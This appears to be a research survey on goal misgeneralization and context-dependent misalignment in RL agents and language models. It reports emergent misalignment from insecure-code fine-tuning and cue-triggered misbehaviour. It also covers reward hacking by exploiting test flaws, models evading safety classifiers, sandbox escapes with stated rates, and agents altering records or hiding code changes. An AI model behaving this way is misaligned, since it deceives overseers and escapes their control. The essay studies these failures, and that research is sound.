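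The affinity scores describe alignment in each situation, which a single number could not do. But the agent that had learned the task also varied its behaviour most between situations, whereas the earlier agent's fault was that it varied its behaviour too little. The agent that had learned the task chopped freely when there were many trees and held back when there were few, and the single goal of getting as much wood as possible in the long run explains both. A change of behaviour at some boundary is therefore not in itself a sign that an agent has several goals or a conditional one.

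That fault also has more than one explanation. Shah and colleagues define goals by behaviour, so they count the agent as pursuing fast chopping. If goals are defined by the agent's internal workings instead, it might already have wanted wood in the long run but not yet learned that trees hardly regrow on a bare grid. This would be closer to suboptimality alignment, because the agent's mistake would be about the world.

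### Following the wrong partner

In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent in a simulated 3D world has to visit coloured spheres in an order it isn't told. It gains reward for each correct visit and loses reward for each wrong one. In training, an expert bot sometimes shows it the correct order, and the agent learns to follow the bot and remember the route after the bot disappears.

In the test, Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a very bad order. The agent followed it anyway and did much worse than a random policy, even though its inputs showed that its reward was falling. "Follow the partner" is a simple objective that matches the intended one as long as the partner is an expert. Nobody had designed this failure, since the agent came from an earlier project on learning by imitation.

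With its view turned upside down, the agent got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. Shah and colleagues do not count this as goal misgeneralization because the agent lacked the ability to succeed.

### An unnecessary question in arithmetic dialogues

Shah and colleagues also found a regional failure in a language model. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten example dialogues. In each, a user asks a computer to evaluate an expression with two unknowns, such as j + o − 6, and the computer asks for their values and then gives the answer. The examples took the place of training, since the model's parameters didn't change. Shah and colleagues then tested the model on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns.

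When the expression had one or three unknown variables, the model generally asked for the values it needed and then answered. It also asked a pointless question when there were no unknowns, even though the prompt had stated that the computer gives the value of the expression when it knows all the variables. Given 6 + 2, for example, it asked what 6 was, and answered 8 once the user had told it.

The number of unknowns divides the task into regions. All the examples had two unknowns, so they fit at least three rules: ask exactly two questions, ask for whatever is missing, or ask for whatever is missing but always ask at least once. The tests with one and three unknowns count against the first rule, and the test with none counts against the second. Someone who ran only the tests with one and three unknowns would have concluded that the model had learned the task.

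The model also made arithmetic mistakes, such as answering −4 for 6 + u when u was −4. These are a separate fault, because the model asked the right question but calculated the answer incorrectly.

### A network drawn to both the cheese and the corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence for several goals in one network. It studies a 3.5-million-parameter network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

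Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training block and the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged at some point, which they call the *decision square*. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In the rest, it either reached the corner or stopped short of both.

Three distances helped to predict whether the network would go to the cheese: the straight-line distances from the cheese to the top-right corner and from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps along the path from the decision square to the cheese. Greater distances made the network less likely to go to the cheese. A statistical model using these distances was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", so it avoided a little over a third of the errors made by always guessing "cheese". The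 network's choice is therefore partly systematic, though much of it remains unexplained.

A single objective could also produce this dependence on distance. A mouse that values both the cheese and the corner, and values each less the longer it takes to reach, would also go for the cheese when it is near. But that mouse's choice should depend on distance only through the number of steps. Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese also predicted the choice after they controlled for steps, as if cheese that looked close attracted the network even from behind a wall.

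This evidence is weak because leaving out that distance lowered the accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and the distance sometimes had no effect in networks trained with cheese blocks of other sizes. The network might instead have a single objective but judge path length badly, using straight-line distance as a rough guide.

Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network. Its activity consists of 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 channels, the high numbers followed the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activity of these channels in each of 200 mazes with activity recorded in another maze. The network's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels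 therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

Changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer often sent the network to a chosen spot. This worked less well for spots far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, which suggests that other parts of the network also respond to cheese.

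*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, an online post about the same study, follows an earlier post on predictions for shard theory. It refers to a "motivational API" in the network, meaning a set of internal controls over its goals. But the cheese channels may only represent where the cheese is. Misleading a mouse about the cheese's position would redirect it too, without changing its goals.

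Another experiment supports this more modest reading. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze and took the difference, which they call the *cheese vector*. Subtracting it made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, and in several mazes had the same effect as removing the cheese from view. If the vector controlled how strongly the network pursued cheese, one might expect adding it to make the network more likely to go there, but it did not.

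They built a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a version of it in which the network could get further into the top right. Adding this vector made the network more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the network less likely to do so. When they added the corner vector and subtracted the cheese vector together, both effects appeared.

These results are evidence against a simple objective of reaching the corner, because the cheese's position clearly influences the network, unlike the coin's position in CoinRun. They also show that experimenters can change the network's tendency to go to the cheese separately from its tendency to go to the corner. They don't settle whether the network has two goals or one objective with two terms, since a network of either kind could respond to the edits in this way.

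The cheese channels may also be specific to this network. A follow-up post, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, reports that its agent has no specialized channels for different targets. Strongly negative activity marks places of interest and becomes much more positive as the agent collects the objects there. If other agents work this way, looking for one channel per goal won't reveal how they choose targets.

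### How many distinguishing levels does training need?

All these failures depend on how rarely training distinguishes the true goal from the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training can accept a policy that always pursues the proxy if few enough levels distinguish the two goals. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. The policy loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so its average loss in training is at most α. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best, it can accept this one when α is no larger than ε. The theorem shows only that training can accept this policy, and whether training finds it depends on which goals the network learns most easily.

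They propose training for the smallest *worst-case* regret, with an adversary choosing the levels on which the policy does worst. A policy that acts optimally in every level has no regret anywhere, so the lowest possible worst case is 0. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in any level, however common the level becomes after deployment. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can produce, and it requires the reward to be correct in each of them.

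Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches in three grid games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. In one game, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to reach the dish. The third, adapted from Langosco and colleagues, rewards the agent for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels mostly have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to collect every key. Test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that has learned to value keys for themselves wastes time collecting keys it doesn't need.

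Under standard training, which samples levels at their ordinary frequency, agents in the corner and key games pursued the proxy until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish game, about 1% was enough to prevent this, and in CoinRun, 2% had been enough. A percentage that works for one task may therefore be too low for another, even among simple games.

The adversarial methods usually needed far fewer such levels. They estimate the agent's regret in each level and train more often on levels where it is high. In the corner game, all of them produced cheese-seeking agents when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The best method, which also makes small edits to levels, succeeded in all three games at 0.001%, or one level in 100,000. But it used the highest possible return for each level, which a program calculated by solving the maze. Designers of more complex systems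 would rarely have that figure.

When the highest possible return in a level was unknown, the methods used the agent's best past return in that level instead. This worked badly in the key game, where an agent rarely does well by chance when there are few chests. Its best past return in those levels was low, so its estimated regret was low too, and the adversary passed over these levels, which were the ones that mattered. In this game, the editing method did worse than standard training.

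Abdel Sadek and colleagues also mapped the regions for the corner game. They kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed, put the cheese in each of 122 positions, and coloured each square by the agent's average return when the cheese was there. With few distinguishing levels and standard training, the agent succeeded only when the cheese was in a small part of the maze. That part grew as the share of distinguishing levels rose or the training method improved. Langosco and colleagues saw a similar gradual change when they enlarged the block of squares where the cheese could appear during training, although their agents still relied on location until the block was quite large.

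Each map shows one trained agent in one layout of walls, so the exact boundaries may not be typical. A map also doesn't show which description of the agent is correct. A mouse that gets the cheese only when the cheese is near its usual place may have a conditional objective, two competing goals, or a single goal of reaching a "corner" that its network represents as a wide area.

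## Mixed motives and setting-dependent behaviour in language models

Abdel Sadek and colleagues could map where their mouse succeeded because the cheese had only 122 possible positions. A language model accepts texts of any length on any subject, so nobody can map all the inputs on which it behaves well. Researchers instead test a few kinds of input. They may ask the same question with and without a certain phrase, or compare the model's behaviour in chats to its behaviour in *agentic* tasks, in which it takes many steps on its own, such as running commands. Several studies have found models that behave as intended in one setting and badly in another.

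### Emergent misalignment

Much of this work builds on a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues. They *fine-tuned* language models, meaning they trained finished models further on a small data set. In this data, an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and gave no warning. The fine-tuned models also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

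The misalignment spreads unevenly across settings and types of request. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that one of the original models, GPT-4o, gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% of the time on prompts that resembled coding tasks. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that such a model may still refuse a direct request for harmful help while giving worse answers to open-ended questions about power or society.

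### Misbehaviour that appears only with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether common remedies remove emergent misalignment or merely confine it to certain inputs. They used versions of eight open-ended questions from the 2025 study, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and had another language model grade the answers.

Researchers fine-tuned models on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient if and only if the dish contained fish. They then asked each question in an ordinary version and a version about fish or the sea. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time when the user wanted quick money in the maritime industry. On a standard test of truthfulness that didn't mention the sea, the model did as well as it had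 before fine-tuning.

A second experiment mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful chats. The cue was an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string.

| Insecure code in the mix | Model | Misaligned answers, no cue | Misaligned answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
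| 90% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

These averages hide differences between questions. GPT-4o's answers about what it would wish for did not get steadily worse as the share of insecure code grew. On some questions, the rate of misaligned answers peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, and repeated training runs suggest that this was not due to chance.

If one conversation in 100 contained the cue, a 22.3% rate of misaligned answers in those conversations would raise the model's overall rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. The increase would probably be smaller, because the eight questions provoke misaligned answers unusually often.

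Further training on good examples helped more. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models trained only on insecure code and fine-tuned them on 10,000 helpful and harmless chats. The rate of misaligned answers fell to almost zero without the cue but was 0.41% with it, about ten times higher, and those answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions. That rate is small, but the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same cue.

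The third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look requested. Developers hope the model will attribute the behaviour to the instruction and behave well once they remove it. In an earlier, related experiment, users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, and Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment in the resulting models. Dubiński and colleagues retested such models with questions that mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 0.3% of the time. Control models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without this wording.

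The cues can be hard to guess. In another test, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When asked for its name in that format, a model trained without inoculation said Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" and excluded one in which the method failed. The other nine almost never gave the name without the instruction, but nearly always gave it with the instruction. Telling them never to adopt unexpected characters also led them to give the name at substantial rates. Results varied widely between training runs, and far fewer cues worked after training with a different inoculation instruction.

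All of these experiments used small-scale supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. Two features of commercial training reduced the problem. When GPT-4.1 learned to give false trivia answers from another model's outputs, it gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time under the exact training instruction, compared with 11.6% when it learned from its own outputs. Including written reasoning with the training answers lowered the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 6.3% to 3.1%.

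### Safety training on chats and failures on tasks

A study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) is closer to commercial practice. According to a summary by Dubiński and colleagues, models in a realistic reinforcement learning set-up learned to reward hack, for example by exploiting flaws in the tests that graded their code, and became misaligned more broadly. MacDiarmid's team then gave the models safety training based on human feedback, using chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared on chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic ones.

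The 70% is the share of the earlier misbehaviour that survived safety training, so a rate of 10% before the training would become 7% after it. It is also the worst result among several evaluations. The pattern resembles the maze results, in which training corrected a proxy goal only when it included enough situations that distinguished the proxy from the true goal. Chats may contain few situations in which a model could exploit a test or interfere with a computer system.

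In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) reversed the order and taught good behaviour first. They trained the open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution whose rules included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation, then used reinforcement learning to reward violations of those rules.

One version rewarded answers to harmful requests only if the requests were in a particular style, and penalized answers to the same requests in plain form. For the original gpt-oss-20b, the rate of seriously harmful answers to new requests in that style rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps, but it barely rose on plain requests. The models trained on the constitution reached 60% after 60 steps and roughly matched the original after 120. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm learned about as slowly, so the delay did not come from that rule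 in particular.

The other version rewarded hacking in coding tasks. The original model's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of new coding problems, and the models trained on the constitution also learned to hack. But they still hacked less than the original on short text tasks unlike those used in training. The constitution therefore still had some effect in one setting, even though the models broke the same rule in another.

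### Results by setting in system cards

Developers often publish a *system card* with a new model to report how it performed in tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives separate results for several settings, and the results did not all change in the same direction.

| Setting | Result for Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|
| Single harmful requests | Slightly fewer harmless responses than Opus 5, mainly on illegal substances |
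| Longer conversations | Better than Opus 5 on biological weapons, worse on surveillance and influence operations |
| Coding and computer use as an agent | Lowest refusal rate for malicious requests among the models tested, and highest rate of help with benign and dual-use security tasks |
| Attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions | Similar to or better than Opus 5 |

The agent tests ran without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products. The two results in that row may have the same cause, because a model that is more willing to help with security work in general would refuse less often in both cases.

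Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports the company's best scores to date on an automated audit of model behaviour. When Anthropic monitored real use inside the company, it still found the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to access a service illegitimately. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, a rate Anthropic calls comparable to that of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases and wasn't pursuing an independent goal.

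Mythos 5 did far worse in another setting. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic put five models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to be isolated. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping, so the test put much more pressure on the models than ordinary work does. The 39% also counts different actions from the monitoring figure, and it is per scenario rather than per completion. Even so, nobody could have estimated it from the monitoring figure.

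Problems in one setting can also change a developer's overall view of risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Progress in one setting may not carry over to others. In July 2026 Anthropic noted substantial progress on its earlier simulated blackmail tests, but it also reported that agents in other simulated workplaces had altered records or hidden a code change.

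Anthropic's April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview describes a spectrum between two kinds of misalignment. In *coherent misalignment*, one broadly consistent misaligned agent is behind most of what the model does, though it may hide this. In *context-dependent misalignment*, the model is better described as several sub-agents, and particular inputs bring out a misaligned one. Anthropic's rough measure of coherence is the share of possible inputs that would trigger misaligned computation. Finding that share would require reading the model's internal workings perfectly.

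Anthropic considers coherent misalignment more dangerous than context-dependent misalignment, because a coherently misaligned model is more likely to notice its best opportunities for harm and can coordinate small actions across conversations. But it should also be easier to find, since more inputs reveal it. A model with a narrow trigger may pass an audit because it really is aligned on every input the auditors try. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* therefore assesses the two separately. It rates unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment as very unlikely, and the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment as low. It lists as a limitation that forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find than expected.

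The developer made these assessments of its own models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that most of the graders come from the same model family, so they may share its blind spots.

### Why training leaves room for mixed motives

A 2025 post, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, uses the point that training selects models by their behaviour to predict which motives are likely to result. Its sequel, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, restates the account in terms of *cognitive patterns*, meaning whatever inside a model drives its choices. A pattern is more likely to influence the deployed model if the actions it causes in training lead training to keep it.

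The sequel describes three kinds of model whose motives would do well by this standard. *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or influence over the deployed model, for its own sake. *Schemers* want that influence as a means to a long-term goal. *Kludges* have narrower aims, such as pleasing the user and making tests pass, that together earn high reward. All three may behave identically in training.

An invented coding agent shows how loosely reward can constrain a mixture. Suppose its learned objective is

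$$O = aU + bT$$

where U is 1 if the code does what the user asked and 0 otherwise, T is 1 if the code passes the tests and 0 otherwise, and a and b are positive weights. When the tests are correct, an honest solution scores a + b, so the agent prefers it whatever the weights are. If a faulty test contradicts the request, an honest solution scores a and a trick that passes the test scores b. Training that rewards passing the test favors agents with b greater than a, but doesn't favor any particular ratio beyond that. Weights of 1 and 2 earn the same reward as weights of 1 and 200.

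In a chat there are no tests to pass, so T is always 0 and all these agents do what the user wants. One fixed objective can therefore lead to good behaviour in chats and hacking in coding tasks. The ratio would matter only when the agent could pass a test by giving up part of what the user wants.

The example shows that mixed motives can survive training. It doesn't show that training favors them over a single goal, and that isn't part of the selection argument. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which of the three kinds emerges depends on "implicit priors", which are properties other than reward that make some motives easier to learn. A single goal that applies everywhere is simple, and training may reinforce it in more situations than it reinforces a narrow aim. This would favor fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. Schemers need an extra reasoning step to check that doing well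 in training still serves their long-term goal. If that step goes unused in training, it may weaken, leaving a fitness-seeker.

The argument that a single goal is simpler is weaker if that goal saves the model little learning. The goal "score well" doesn't specify how to write a program or answer a question. If the model has to learn all the same skills and habits anyway, the general goal is one more thing to learn.

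Redwood Research expects real motives to be blurred versions of these types, and warns that some of its predictions are sensitive to even a small amount of long-term power-seeking. It also cites Carlsmith's related distinction between models that play along with training for the sake of reward itself and models that do so to achieve some other goal. A mixed model could play along for both reasons, to different degrees.

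A fitness-seeker and a kludge should behave most differently when new options appear. A capable fitness-seeker might seize control of its own reward in a way it had never practised. A kludge is less likely to, because its aims are tied to familiar tasks. Redwood Research suggests an "honest test" for reward-seeking, in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its weights and training inside an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The test may fail if the model doesn't believe the offer. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* judges that current systems' misalignment is "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking.

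The sequel acknowledges that the selection model leaves out an AI system's own reflection on what it wants, which may be the main cause of its motives. It also predicts that motives will change during deployment as AI systems gain better memory and communicate more with one another.

### Other explanations for uneven behaviour

Mixed motives are only one way to explain these results. A language model learns from human writing to continue text in the voices of many characters, so fine-tuning may make a bad character easier to bring out. On this view, the Hitler instruction changes which character the model plays, and the model has no lasting goal behind the character. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that their models learned "conditional personas" of this kind.

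In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on test prompts, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, could predict fine-grained differences in alignment scores afterwards. This gives some indirect support to the idea that part of the unevenness may come from characters or associations the model already had.

The results count against the simplest versions of the persona explanation. A model that merely copied its fine-tuning examples would not give bad advice about making money after training on poisoned fish recipes. One fixed bad persona would not explain why GPT-4o went from under 0.4% to 22.3% when the instruction about format changed. Khursheed and colleagues also found that reminding their models of the constitution did not bring harmful answers close to their earlier rate, which a momentary slip out of character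 would not explain.

The reasoning of those models is harder to interpret. An argument that their rules did not cover the request preceded 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model after the same reinforcement learning. The constitution evidently still influenced what they wrote, even though it no longer prevented harmful answers. This could reflect a conflict between two motives, or a learned habit of mentioning rules before answering.

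Another explanation is that the model has picked up accidental patterns in its training data. This data comes from many sources, each with its own purpose and format, and a model may connect a behaviour with the format it appeared in. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined models that wrongly rejected true facts. Removing examples that taught them to reject false claims reduced the problem, and so did adding examples that accepted true ones. Such patterns would explain why a Python template or an instruction with the opposite meaning can work as a cue, but they explain less well why the cue brings out misbehaviour on so many unrelated subjects.

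Plain inconsistency can't explain the large differences between matched prompts, since the control models stayed near zero on both versions. It may explain more of the variation between training runs. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some inoculated models never said they were Hitler, while others did so 90% of the time.

Lack of ability is also a poor explanation for most of the misbehaviour. The fish-recipe model kept its truthfulness score, and in several tests Dubiński and colleagues excluded incoherent answers before calculating the rates. But ability may matter where a model seems to behave well. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that apparently safe behaviour can result from misunderstanding the task.

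A model might also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, which makes the 3.1% escape rate harder to interpret. Anthropic suppressed internal signals linked to such suspicion in Mythos Preview and tested the model again. Some misbehaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with misuse, but deception and power-seeking changed little.

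None of these studies by itself shows that a model has a single internal objective. Most of them measure only what models write or do. Zhang and colleagues recorded internal activity that predicts scores, but they did not identify anything the model uses to rank its plans. A fixed mixture such as aU + bT, a set of personas, or one hidden goal that the model pursues only when its input suggests it is unobserved could produce the same rates in the same settings. Letting a model choose whether to enter the setting in which it misbehaves, as in the light-switch test from the maze, might distinguish some of these possibilities.

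## Estimating the degree when the objective cannot be read

Reward distances can't be applied to a trained network whose objective nobody can read. Most estimates of alignment therefore rely on behaviour: how often, where and how consistently a model goes wrong, and which goal best explains what it does.

### What a single rate hides

The simplest estimate is the misbehaviour rate, the share of a model's results on a set of test tasks that a grader marks as unacceptable. Suppose the tasks fall into twenty regions of equal size, and two imaginary models both have a rate of 5%. Model P misbehaves on 5% of the tasks in every region, while Model Q misbehaves on every task in one region and on none in the other nineteen.

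| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 5% | 5% |
| Rate in the worst region | 5% | 100% |
| Average rate if half of all use moves into Q's bad region | 5% | 50% |
| Rate found by testers who skip that region | 5% | 0% |

The average predicts the number of failures only if deployment has the same mix of tasks as the test. The worst-region rate is a ceiling for any mix of these regions, but it is hard to estimate. With ten tests per region, there is an 83% chance that model P fails at least twice in some region, so its worst observed rate will probably be 20% or more. Small samples can also make a rate look too low, since ten tests without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 26%.

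Reporting each region separately, with its number of tests, lets readers see both problems. But testers must first choose the regions. If they group Q's bad region with four good ones, they will see a rate of 20% and may mistake it for a moderate fault spread over the whole group.

Averaging over kinds of misbehaviour can hide just as much. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026; SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning) reports tests of language models that other researchers had trained on a written philosophy meant to reduce self-interested behaviour. The measure is the mean of two rates from staged scenarios, one for murder and one for exfiltration (smuggling data out). Adding an earlier stage of training on synthetic documents lowered the mean from 12.3% to 4.3%. Exfiltration fell from 20.0% to zero, but murder rose from 4.7%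 to 8.7%. If each murder rate comes from the usual 300 runs, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty.

A rate also depends on the system around the model. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, treat deployed behaviour as a function of the model's weights, the scaffolding around it (prompts, memory, tools and interface) and the context in which people use it. They compared three models under four sets of instructions. Telling the models to help users check the answers raised one model's score on that behaviour to the maximum and made no difference to another's. They recommend a profile of results instead of a single score. On this view, a region has to specify the set-up as well as the task, and a table of rates for the model alone may not apply to a product built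 on it.

### Errors made by the grader

Language models often do the grading, and they make mistakes. In a validation check, de la Fuente and Conmy found that an earlier grader, GPT-4.1, had flagged murder about twice as often as it should have. The error was also larger for some models than for others. An uneven error can reverse the ranking of the models, whereas doubling every rate would preserve it. If the true rates are 6% and 8% and the grader doubles only the first, the safer model appears worse, at 12% to 8%.

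Measuring two models on separate occasions adds another source of error. In one comparison, a gap of 0.083 shrank to 0.002 when the researchers measured both models together. Running more tests on each occasion would not remove a shift that affects the whole batch. Where possible, the researchers now test the models they want to compare in the same session. Otherwise, they measure the original, unmodified model again in each batch and combine batches only if its results agree with earlier ones. If any grading call fails, their program reports no rate, because counting missing grades as good behaviour would make a model look safer.

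The same caution applies to comparisons between regions. A grader that over-flags one model may also over-flag one subject or format, which would make a uniform fault look like a regional one.

### Consistent and erratic errors

Repeating a task can distinguish model P from model Q even if nobody knows where the regions lie. In thirty attempts at the same task, P usually fails once or twice, while Q fails every time or not at all.

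Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, build a measure on this idea. They split a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model's errors are perfectly consistent and 1 if they come entirely from variance.

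We can apply this to P and Q by counting a bad result as 1 and a good one as 0. A model that fails a task with probability p has an error of p, a squared bias of p² and a variance of p(1 − p). For P, the squared bias is 0.0025 and the variance is 0.0475, so its error-incoherence is 95%. For Q, the variance is zero on every task, so its error-incoherence is 0%.

Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, using science questions, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions about safety. Errors became more erratic as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, even across attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were less erratic than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be more erratic on the hardest, although that trend was noisy. These models date from 2025, so the results may not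 describe current ones.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a simple function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers suggest that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

They predict that advanced AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their evidence for this is limited, because exam questions and programming exercises give a model few chances to gain by pursuing another goal. They also split the bias itself:

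$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

The first part is how far the model departs, on average, from the training objective, and the second is how far the training objective departs from what its designers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks but worry that it would dominate wherever designers specify the training objective badly.

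The first part includes the consistent errors of a pseudo-aligned model, but it also includes other kinds of consistent error. For example, a model with a false belief about chemistry may give the same wrong answer every time while trying to answer correctly.

Misbehaviour with a clear pattern can also look like noise. In the tests on science and general knowledge, each sample's prompt contained a different random set of worked examples. Suppose a model always misbehaves when those examples mention fish, and half of the sets do. It fails half the time on any one question, and half of its error counts as variance under the formula. If the examples were held fixed, the same behaviour would count entirely as bias.

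The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. Averaging would therefore help model P but not model Q. Averaging is also impractical for real-world actions, which often can't be undone and retried.

Separating bias from variance requires a known correct answer. On open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues could measure how much the answers varied but not their bias, because they had no correct answer to compare them with.

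### Which goal explains the behaviour

A consistent failure in a new setting can mean that the model has a wrong goal or that it has lost the ability to act sensibly. Langosco and colleagues separate the two with a test that compares two kinds of explanation for a path τ through an environment. The path is explained either by an "agent" that pursues some reward R or by a "device" that follows some fixed rule d and has no goal.

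$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The weights η represent how plausible each reward or rule is before the path is observed. When the model earns little reward in the new setting, Langosco and colleagues call the failure goal misgeneralization if the agent explanation gives the model's paths a higher probability, on average, than the device explanation does. If the device explanation gives them the higher probability, the model has lost its ability.

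They tried this on a small grid where any open square could be the goal. A lower number in the middle columns means a better explanation.

| Path | −log p, agent | −log p, device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in the training layout | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal's old position after it moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck when the starting point moves | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
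| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The researchers generated these paths to represent the four types, so the result shows that the definition works on clear cases but doesn't show that it would classify a trained network correctly. They acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in large environments.

The figure of 0.9999 is the probability that the path has some goal behind it, not a degree of alignment. The path to the wrong square scores as highly as the path to the right one. The same method can give a probability to each possible goal. A result of 60% for "cheese" and 40% for "corner" expresses uncertainty about which of the two goals a mouse has. That the mouse values both is a separate hypothesis, which the method can find only if someone has included it among the possible goals.

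MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead score how well one particular goal explains a policy. For each level of success that is possible on the goal, they take the most random policy that achieves it. Together these policies represent everything one might expect from a system that pursues the goal with some degree of competence. The score, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, compares the best of these predictions with a blind guess:

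$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_D \big(\log \pi'(D) - \log \tfrac{1}{|D|}\big)\Big]$$

Here U is the goal, Π_U is the set of predicted policies, π is the policy under study, and |D| is the number of options at decision D. Each predicted policy may depend on anything the decision-maker can observe.

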